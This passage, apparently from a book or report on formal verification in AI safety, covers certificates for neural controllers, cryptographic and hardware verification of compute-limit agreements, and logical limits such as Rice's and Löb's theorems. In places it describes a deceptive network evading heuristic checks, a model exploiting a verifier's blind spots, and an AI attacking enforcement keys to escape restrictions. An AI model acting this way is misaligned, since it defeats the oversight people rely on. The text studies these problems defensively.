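Abate and colleagues find such functions automatically. A learner trains a small network to act as V on a sample of points. A solver then searches the whole region for a point where V does not fall or is not positive. If it finds one, the learner adds that point to the sample and trains again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, V is a certificate for the system. In the example, the third attempt succeeded with a network of two hidden units. The method does not always finish. At the same distance, networks with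 two hidden layers of five units each ran out of time.

The same approach can certify a controller that is itself a neural network. Let π(x) be the controller's action in state x and f(x, u) the state that follows action u. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the system and V into one function,

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))),

and a network verifier tries to prove that F is positive away from the target. Developers can train π and V together, using each counterexample to correct both.

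To prove safety, engineers often use a barrier function instead. It is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero at the start. No permitted step takes it from zero or below to a positive value, so the system can never become unsafe. In the shield example with the tank and pump, one barrier function is the water level, plus 2 if the pump is running, minus 10.

The certified systems are still small. The 2026 competition included questions about V in 80 regions for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the condition held in 68 regions and found violations in the other 12. The tool's developers had proposed these questions. They had replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations. Another set of questions had 12 certificates for systems with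 two to six variables, covering every state within fixed limits. The winner proved six of the certificates correct and refuted the other six.

When a system is partly random, a certificate can guarantee a minimum probability of success. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) describes a method that divides a task into stages and trains a controller and a certificate for each. If each of three successive stages has at least a 99% chance of success, whatever state the previous stage ends in, the whole task has at least a 97% chance. The prototype navigated nine simulated rooms.

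### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

A verifier that treats a network as an unstructured mass of numbers must check a huge number of cases. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might reduce that number. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list.

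If the list has four numbers between 0 and 63, a proof by exhaustion has to run the network on 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Suppose researchers find that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one with the most attention. A proof can then check how strongly the network favours the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs, and combine the results into a lower limit on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that this tests the explanation, since a more faithful one gives a shorter proof or a better limit.

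The method had problems even on these simple networks. An explanation never accounts for every number in a network, and the unexplained remainder causes small errors. A proof has to assume that these errors all combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and regard them as a key obstacle.

*BlockCert* (2025) shows how the errors grow in a larger model. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simplified versions and measures the error εᵢ that each replacement introduces. If block j can multiply a difference in its input by at most Lⱼ, the total error is at most

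the sum, over all blocks i, of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over the later blocks).

Lean has checked the theorem behind this bound. But if each block in a 22-block model can double the errors it receives, an error in the first block could grow by a factor of about two million. *BlockCert* also measured the errors only on sample texts, so it does not offer a guarantee for all inputs.

### Estimates in place of proofs

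The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has proposed giving up certainty and using heuristic arguments to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. These arguments assume that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they are not. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained errors of 0.01, each of which could be positive or negative. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, but if the errors are independent, the total will typically be only about 0.1.

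Unlike a valid proof, such an estimate may need correcting when somebody finds a new argument. If two units are each active on half of all inputs, the first estimate is that they are active together on a quarter of them. If someone then notices that the units have identical weights, the estimate rises to a half.

These estimates are attractive mainly because they might reveal failures too rare for testing to find. In 2024 two of the centre's researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity, which is closer to a heuristic argument, gave better estimates than random testing, but deliberately choosing inputs likely to cause the output gave better estimates still.

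Assuming that a network's units behave independently is reasonable for accidental errors but risky if the network might be deceptive. Training or an attacker could produce units that work together only on one rare input, and the estimate would miss this until somebody discovered the connection.

### No formula for "not deceptive"

People often object that the weights of a large model are intractable, and with present methods they are. Faster computers, better verifiers and more verifiable networks would address the problem of size, but verification would still require a specification of what to prove.

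The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition show the difference. Each has only 4,000 parameters, and the best verifiers settled all 1,080 questions about them. One classifier is meant to recognise medical queries that a chatbot should handle carefully, and the other to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box contains points that match no sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so the classifier can still misunderstand a real user even when the proof is complete.

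Robustness is no substitute for honesty either. A model that tells the same lie however a question is worded is perfectly robust.

One might define deception as asserting something that the model internally represents as false. To prove that a network never does this, people would have to identify how it represents every claim it might make, and show that they had done so correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the question of how confident anyone can be in an explanation when several different ones fit the same behaviour. It also notes that interpretability methods do not directly address how to specify what an aligned model should do. The definition would also be too narrow, because people can deceive with true statements. For example, a seller can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that a car passed its inspection without mentioning that this was six years ago.

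A developer could instead train a second network N to score how harmful a response is, and try to prove that for every prompt x,

N(M(x)) ≤ 0.01,

where M is the model. This is a precise statement, and a powerful enough verifier might one day settle it. But if N has a blind spot, M could satisfy the theorem by staying inside it, and training M to pass the verification would push it in that direction.

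## Could proofs let rivals verify each other's AI commitments?

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Each suspects the other of cheating, and neither will hand over its weights or code. Verifying such an agreement avoids the hardest problem with proofs about neural networks, which is defining honesty or harm. The states only need to verify which model ran, on which software, and with how much computation. Cryptography and secure hardware can already support some of these claims for machines that both sides know about. They cannot show that no other machines exist, so the easiest way to break the agreement is to use hidden ones.

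### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that a particular answer came from the model it registered last month. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later match to different weights. It then writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy the equations and fit the fingerprint.

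Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the verifier checks random combinations instead. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual method, called sumcheck. Suppose the company claims that four hidden numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, add up to 10. The formula

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The company sends h(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 7 = 10, then picks a random number, say 5, and works out h(5) = 23.
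2. The company sends k(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + y. The verifier checks that k(0) + k(1) = 11 + 12 = 23, then picks another random number, say 7, and works out k(7) = 18.
3. The company uses its commitment to prove that g(5, 7) really is 18.

If the company had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to replace h with a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the company would have to lie again in the second step and face the same risk. If the verifier chooses from p numbers, the chance of a lie going undetected is at most 2/p, and in many systems p is around 2²⁵⁶. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round. Real systems also disguise the messages so that they reveal nothing about the hidden numbers.

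The work is quick for the verifier but slow for the company, which has to redo the model's arithmetic in a form that suits the proof and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues measured the cost for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Computation | Time to prove | Multiple of ordinary running time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341 |
| One layer, 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249 |
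| One fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 |
| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 |

For other published systems that prove a model was run correctly, reported proving times range from about 10 to 1,000 times the ordinary running time. The company Attestable reports a much faster system, which proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. That is fast enough for a conversation, but Xia and colleagues give no ordinary running time for comparison.

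Rivals may also find that the proofs reveal too much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier zero-knowledge systems hide a model's weights but not its architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a proof that takes milliseconds to produce but includes some of the weights.

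### From one answer to a whole training run

Most proposed agreements limit training. If proving a computation takes 11,100 times as long as running it, proving every step of a 30-day training run would take more than 900 years on the same hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead has the developer prove how the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted. But the score does not show how much computation the training used, and a developer could have trained the model to do badly on any test of dangerous abilities.

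Another approach is to record the training and check samples of it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the weights and data at each step, so that others can challenge particular steps later. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the checkers replay k steps chosen at random, they find at least one false step with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the training steps are false, replaying 300 steps chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that works roughly this way and adds 11–36% to the training time. A zero-knowledge proof would add far more, but the replays run inside secure hardware, which both sides then have to trust.

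### Attestation by secure hardware

A processor with attestation holds a secret key traceable to its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with the key, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's version also encrypts the links between the chips in a multi-chip system, which matters because training a large model takes many chips.

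Attestation shows that a machine loaded the program with a particular fingerprint, but it doesn't show what that program does. A formal proof can show that the same program never, for example, sends weights out of the building unencrypted. The program can be public while the weights stay secret, because a proof that holds for every possible set of weights can be checked without seeing any of them.

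The weak point is the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that this kind of hardware is not designed to resist an attacker with physical access, because manufacturers gave up some protection for speed. In one attack, researchers tapped the connection to a computer's memory and exploited the fact that identical data looked the same after encryption. Cloud customers can rely on the cloud company to guard the machines, but under an arms agreement the party under suspicion would be guarding them. China would also have to trust signing keys that trace back to an American company.

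Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to remove the need for that trust. They would split the light in every optical fibre that enters or leaves a data centre and record fingerprints of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have it examined in a facility that keeps it secret. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but have not reported building one.

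### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, go further by putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all the data and instructions that pass in or out. The guarantee processor can sign claims about the AI chip's work, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computation), without revealing the exact number. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design, which ARIA commissioned and Dalrymple first proposed.

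If anybody tries to open the enclosure, a mechanism separate from the guarantee processor wipes the secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip. The separation is meant to stop anyone from triggering this mechanism remotely. The guarantee processor can just verify claims, or it can enforce rules by refusing to let the chip run. For instance, it could require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrives.

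The guarantee processor's software is a good candidate for formal verification because it can be small and the designers want it to be open source. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites HACMS as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. HACMS is evidence that such a component can be proved correct, but a proof about the software can't show that the enclosure will withstand attack by a state's best laboratory.

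Some of the hardware needed for such verification already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations and checks signatures on its software. But the counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them, so a cheat might alter them. Ansari rates the full design as needing further research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the chips to spread widely. One team in PL Network's directory reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies. These are useful early steps, but demonstrating a prototype is much easier than building hardware that can resist a determined state.

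### A cap on the computation in a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four cap the computation in a training run: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Suppose an agreement sets the cap at 10²⁵ and every declared chip has a guarantee processor.

Each processor counts the operations on its chip and signs the count along with fingerprints of the model before and after. The total for a model is

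C(new model) = C(model it started from) + the sum of the counts on all chips.

Without the first term, a developer could train with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, save the model, and start a "new" run of the same size from the saved copy. Each run would be under the cap, but the formula adds them to get 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the cap. The processors report only whether the total is within the cap. Engineers could prove that the accounting software never records less than the processors counted, whatever sequence of saving, loading and merging the developer chooses.

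This count still works when a developer splits a training run between sites, as long as every site has the processors, because the counts from all the sites can be added together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that splitting a run does get around a rule that exempts small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

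The rule may also leave out computation that matters. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model use more computation on each question. Either can make a model more capable without exceeding the cap.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 might manage in training, a secret site would reach each cap in these times:

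| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Poor, since its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Good by satellite, unless somebody hides it deliberately |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Very good, though hiding it is not impossible |

With a cap of 10²⁵, a well-hidden site of 10,000 chips could therefore break the agreement in a month while every proof from the declared sites remained valid. A cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a cap meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall over time, which makes cheating easier to hide. Finding secret sites depends on satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers and spies, and better proofs would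 not make it easier.

### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

Under the flexHEG design, the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states. Whoever approves the software updates can stop the chips by withholding updates. Requiring every state in the group to approve an update would let any one of them block an urgent security repair, while requiring only a majority would let that majority shut down the minority's data centres. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone else such leverage. A partial remedy is to list some uses that no later update can forbid.

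Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". For example, a government could use it to cut off its opponents' access to AI. They propose requiring several major states to approve each rule, which offers some protection against abuse by one state but little against repression that all of them favour. Hardware that only verifies claims is safer in this respect because it cannot switch anything off.

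Enforcement hardware is also a tempting target. An attacker who stole the keys for approving updates could disable data centres across the world, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. A very capable AI trying to escape its restrictions would have reason to look for the same weakness. For these reasons, verification without enforcement is the better starting point. It can't stop a violation automatically, but states could still respond to one themselves.

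Whether they would keep the agreement depends on what cheating offers. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when it would be stable. The thresholds they report roughly fit the following calculation. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning an AI race be worth v, and losing or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is c and a cheat who avoids one wins with probability w, cheating is worth

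(1 − c) · w · v.

With c = 0.1, w = 0.75 and v = 1.5, this comes to 1.01, about the same as keeping the agreement. Faster detection lowers w, which makes cheating less attractive. Verification does not affect v, and a state that expects victory to be worth three times the status quo would cheat unless w fell below 37%.

States also have to want an agreement, and ARIA has concluded that one on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still see room for the two countries to cooperate, and suggest that both develop verification tools in a way each can trust. That seems wise, since neither side is likely to rely on an inspection device the other designed alone.

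### Tying a proof to the system in use

A company could prove that one program is safe and then run another. Xia and colleagues found a small version of this problem in their own tests, where their modified copy of one proof system would still accept a proof if someone changed the model's weights, because the code did not connect the weights to the claim. They also describe an attack on sound proofs of this kind, in which a provider picks weights that make a supposedly large model compute only what a much smaller one would.

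Before relying on a proof, a regulator therefore needs to confirm several things:

- The theorem states the agreed rule. As with proof-carrying code, the regulator should generate the theorem from the program instead of accepting the company's version.
- The fingerprint of the program in the proof matches the one that the hardware signed.
- The signed report is new. The regulator can send a random number for the hardware to include, so that the company cannot reuse an old report.
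- The program cannot load different code after it starts, since the fingerprint may cover only what was there at launch.
- Every machine that serves the public passes the same checks, not just the one on display.

If these checks succeed, other organisations can rely on a formal proof more easily than on an auditor's opinion. A regulator in another country can rerun the proof checker without trusting the company or its auditors. But the regulator has to accept the same specification, system model and axioms, and the proof covers only the exact compiled program that was verified.

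Updates can also invalidate a proof. If a proof about the monitoring software holds for all possible weights, it still applies after the weights change, but not after the software changes. A proof of a model's test score applies only to the weights the company committed to, so even a small amount of further training requires a new proof. Regulators would need to decide in advance which changes a company may make without proving its claims again.

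## Do theorems of logic rule out proofs of AI safety?

Demanding a new proof after every update makes sense only if such proofs can exist. Theorems of logic do not rule out proving that a particular system has a particular safety property, although some researchers argue that they do for very capable AI. The theorems are correct, but they concern procedures that would have to judge every possible program. They are a bigger problem for an AI system that has to justify replacing itself with a smarter one.

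### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, somebody could write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to predict whether p stops when given its own code. D then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that p stops and stopping if H predicts that p runs forever. If D receives its own code, H's prediction is wrong either way.

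Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly everything people might want to know about what a program does. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

For a safety property, the proof takes a few lines. Take any program P, isolated so that it cannot touch the computer's files, and build a new program Q that does two things:

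1. Run P.
2. Delete every file on the computer.

Q reaches the second step only if P stops, so Q is safe exactly when P never stops. A checker that could always determine whether a program is safe could therefore determine whether any program P stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

The theorem allows checkers that reject any program they cannot show to be safe. For example, a checker could reject every program that contains a command to delete files. No program it approved could delete anything, but it would also reject a harmless program that deletes files only if the square of a whole number is negative. Rust's compiler similarly rejects some harmless programs so that it can exclude memory errors from the rest. With proof-carrying code, the program's author must supply the proof of safety, so the recipient does not need a procedure that can find one for every safe program.

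### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to AI. It describes a control program that lets an AI run on a given input only if doing so will not harm humans. The paper's version of Q runs an arbitrary program and then harms people, so no procedure can decide for every program and input whether harm will result, even if harm is precisely defined.

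"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies a result about programs in general to a single superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its input is as complicated as the state of the world. The paper concludes that total containment is impossible and that people will at best have to live with a small rate of error.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The reply adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

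That last point is a larger concession than necessary. A useful AI probably will run programs that nobody has checked, as coding agents already do, but a system that runs any program can still have provable limits. For example, seL4 is provably safe from any program run on it, even though nobody can predict whether all those programs will stop. The argument by Alfonseca and colleagues requires that any running program be able to take the harmful action. They assume this too, by giving the superintelligence's programming language an explicit command that harms humans.

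They dismiss formal verification on the grounds that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation. But C is such a language, and seL4's C code had been formally verified more than a decade earlier. Harm is hard to define and the world is hard to model. These difficulties are unrelated to Rice's theorem, and they are much better reasons to doubt that anyone can prove a superintelligence harmless.

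### What happened to the busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to convey how hard containment would be in practice. The problem concerns Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, following rules that depend on which of a few internal states the machine is in. In one version, the task is to find the largest number of steps that any machine with n states can take before it stops. No procedure can solve this for every n. In 2021 the answer for five states was still unknown, because nobody had proved that about 40 unusual machines run forever.

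A group of mostly amateur volunteers determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is 47,176,870 steps, with a proof that Rocq has checked. In 1990 one researcher predicted that nobody would ever prove the value. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but eliminating redundant ones left 181,385,789 for which the group had to decide whether each halts.

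The volunteers worked around Turing's theorem by writing many partial deciders, each recognising one kind of endless behaviour. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that can answer "unknown" as well as "halts" or "does not halt". In the final proof, none of the deciders could classify 13 of the machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these machines enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so running it would never have shown whether it halts.

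The success does not extend far beyond five states. Some six-state machines appear to pose hard mathematical problems, and a machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Small programs can therefore be extremely hard to analyse. But the volunteers had to analyse every five-state machine, whereas engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify.

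### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that an AI system can have at most two of three properties, which they define strictly:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI (artificial general intelligence):** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

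In the simplest version of the proof, A is a predictable AI system that always gives an answer, and G is a program that asks A whether G always stops. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system cannot answer that G always stops, because the answer would be false. So A must give another answer, and G stops. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always stops, but A can never give that answer, so by the definition above, A is not an AGI.

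Teaching A the answer does not help, because somebody can write a new program that consults the improved system. Letting A give probabilities does not help either. If A always stops and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth, some program still provably stops at least 99% of the time, yet A gives no answer about it.

The proof is sound, but its definition of AGI is so strict that even reliable people don't meet it. Suppose a program G emails a careful mathematician, Alice, then runs forever if she replies that G always stops, and stops otherwise. Alice cannot truthfully send that reply, but colleagues who trust her can prove that G stops. They are no cleverer than Alice and succeed only because G consults her instead of them.

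Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result also does little to undermine the use of proofs for safety. If a gatekeeper answers "don't know" about a program like G, the loss is small, because the blocked program is harmless and was designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Systems that keep changing

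*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that people can certify one fixed system in one finite environment, though this may take enormous resources. Its main claim is about systems that rewrite themselves. It applies Rice's theorem to a new property, whether a program's safety status stays the same after its next change, and shows that for a broad class of changes no procedure can decide this for every program. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

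The conclusion does not follow, because it is about programs already known to be safe, while the theorem covers programs that were unsafe to begin with. Suppose the change replaces every program with one fixed program that is known to be unsafe. This meets all the theorem's conditions, yet anybody can tell that a safe program will become unsafe.

Some kinds of change do cause the problem that Gumbau Mezquita describes. If a safe system replaces itself with any program it is given, then predicting whether it will stay safe requires judging arbitrary programs, which Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can do in general. But a system can also keep changing forever and stay provably safe. For example, a chess program could add an opening to its repertoire every day and pass every move through the same legality check. If the first version has the check and no update can alter it, every later version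 will play only legal moves. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem no longer applies if the permitted changes are restricted, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

The paper also argues that one AI cannot certify another, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs a supervisor. The argument leaves out proof checkers, which can be far simpler than the systems whose proofs they check.

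Another theorem in the paper shows that any scheme that looks only at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs can be fooled, because the system can behave perfectly on those inputs and badly on all the others, and can keep doing so after every change. This is a reason to use proofs, which do not rely on a sample of behaviour.

If a system may change itself without limit, the theorems imply that a checker that never approves an unsafe change must also fail to approve some safe ones. A developer who insists on proofs will therefore miss some improvements that a less careful rival can adopt.

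### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro take nearly the opposite view, that every truly safe system can be proved safe. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, but that theorem covers only statements that hold in every model of the axioms, meaning every mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. A safety property can hold in the intended model and fail in another, in which case the theorem does not guarantee a proof.

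Blanchard and colleagues describe a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops only if it finds one. This machine can take the place of P in the program that deletes files. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine never stops and the program never deletes a file. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that the program is safe.

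This does not contradict the completeness theorem. If ZF is consistent, it has models whose "whole numbers" include extra ones, larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. In some of these models, the machine stops after one of those extra numbers of steps. No real computer can reach such a step, so an attacker has nothing to exploit, even though ZF cannot prove the program safe. People could prove it safe by adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom, but the stronger system would have an unprovable statement of its own.

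Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that real computers are finite, so a proof could list every state that an undisturbed computer passes through before it repeats one. But for a computer with just 300 bits of memory, the list could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The argument is more useful for systems that interact with the outside world, where the axioms usually leave some facts unspecified. Suppose engineers cannot prove that a tank never overflows because their axioms do not state how long the pump runs after a stop command. The completeness theorem guarantees a model of those axioms in which the tank overflows, perhaps because the pump runs for an extra minute. The real pump may stop at once, so the missing proof is not evidence of danger, but it can lead the engineers to see that they need to measure how long the pump runs.

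### The Gödel machine

An AI that improves itself could have to prove that each change is a good one before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives a design for such a system. It starts with some ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function u that scores how well its whole life goes. The search looks for a new program together with a proof that

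u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep searching).

When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof search itself.

The machine avoids hasty changes because it compares the new program with further searching as well as with the current program. If the expected result of waiting for a better rewrite were higher, the inequality would be false, and consistent axioms that correctly describe the situation could not prove it.

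The machine can compare the two utilities without calculating either exactly. Suppose it has a million steps left and each attempt at a proof takes 100 steps, so it can make 10,000 attempts. A rewrite takes 2,000 steps to install and cuts each attempt to 50 steps. That leaves 998,000 steps, enough for 19,960 attempts. If more attempts can only help, the rewrite is worth making, whatever the attempts achieve.

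Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but this does not worry him because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He dismisses the problem too quickly, since people routinely improve software by relying on tests. His argument about Rice's theorem is stronger, because the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

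The design guarantees usefulness as u measures it, which amounts to safety only if u includes everything that matters and the axioms about the environment are true. The proof search also remains a problem, because a new program may act on proofs that nobody has found yet, and the old program has to establish in advance that their conclusions are true.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □S for "S has a proof in T". It seems natural for a system that reasons with T to accept □S → S, meaning that if S has a proof, S is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is almost never possible:

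if T proves □S → S, then T already proves S.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as the program D did. L is equivalent to □L → S, which means "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then T proves □L → S. T also proves □L, because T can verify any actual proof. Together these give a proof of S. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □L → □S.
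2. By assumption T proves □S → S. Combining this with the first step, T proves □L → S.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. L now has a proof, so T proves □L. With the second step, T proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to saying that T never proves 0 = 1. A system that proved this about itself would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again.

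Suppose an AI takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The AI cannot foresee what the successor will do, or it would not need a smarter one. It knows only that □(b is safe) will hold for any action b the successor takes. To approve the successor, it has to infer "b is safe" from □(b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication only for actions that T already proves safe. The AI would have to find those proofs itself, action by action, which would waste the successor's greater ability.

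Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, where much of this work first appeared, explains the name of the wider problem. An agent that builds a successor like itself, which then builds another, is tiling itself, much as identical tiles cover a floor.

An AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own. Let T₁ be the axioms T plus the statement that whatever T proves about safety is true. An AI using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only one with even weaker axioms. If the first AI's axioms add 100 such statements to T, each covering the axioms before it, the statements run out after 100 generations.

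### Partial solutions

Most of the work on this problem came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. At MIRI in 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle and several partial solutions. One adds a number κ whose value the axioms don't determine. If κ is above zero, a successor's proof that a statement holds for κ counts as showing that it holds for κ − 1. Löb's argument needs a proof of a statement to imply that same statement, so the step from κ to κ − 1 blocks it. Since the value of κ is left open, each system in the chain can use the same axioms as the last. But the method directly guarantees only statements that mention κ, such as "nothing unsafe happens in the next κ steps", and it looks more like a trick than an account of why the successor deserves trust.

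MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on what they call Vingean reflection. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a novelist who observed that an author cannot predict exactly what a smarter character would do. An AI that approves a smarter successor likewise cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, so it has to reason about the successor's actions in general terms instead of listing them.

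Also in 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of the theory in the proof assistant HOL4. They added an axiom, unprovable from HOL's ordinary axioms, that an enormous infinite set exists. This let them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL, and so pass from "this statement has a proof" to the statement itself. The extra axiom does the same job as the extra layer in T₁. To repeat the step for a chain of successors, they assumed an infinite series of such sets. They showed that a proof assistant can handle this kind of reasoning mechanically, but they did not build an AI that replaces itself.

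The AI could also take a much simpler approach and accept any successor that T proves will act only on proofs in T. This is a statement about how a program works, and Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving it. The AI never proves that the successor's actions will be safe. People conclude that because they trust T, as they do whenever they rely on a proof. In effect, the proof checker stays the same while the system that searches for proofs gets better.

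This is enough if people are willing to keep one logic and one checker in place. It does not explain how an AI could justify moving to a stronger logic, or how it should treat a machine with a different design. Those questions matter if an AI is to rebuild itself completely without human judgment, which is the situation people have most reason to avoid.

### What self-improving systems do now

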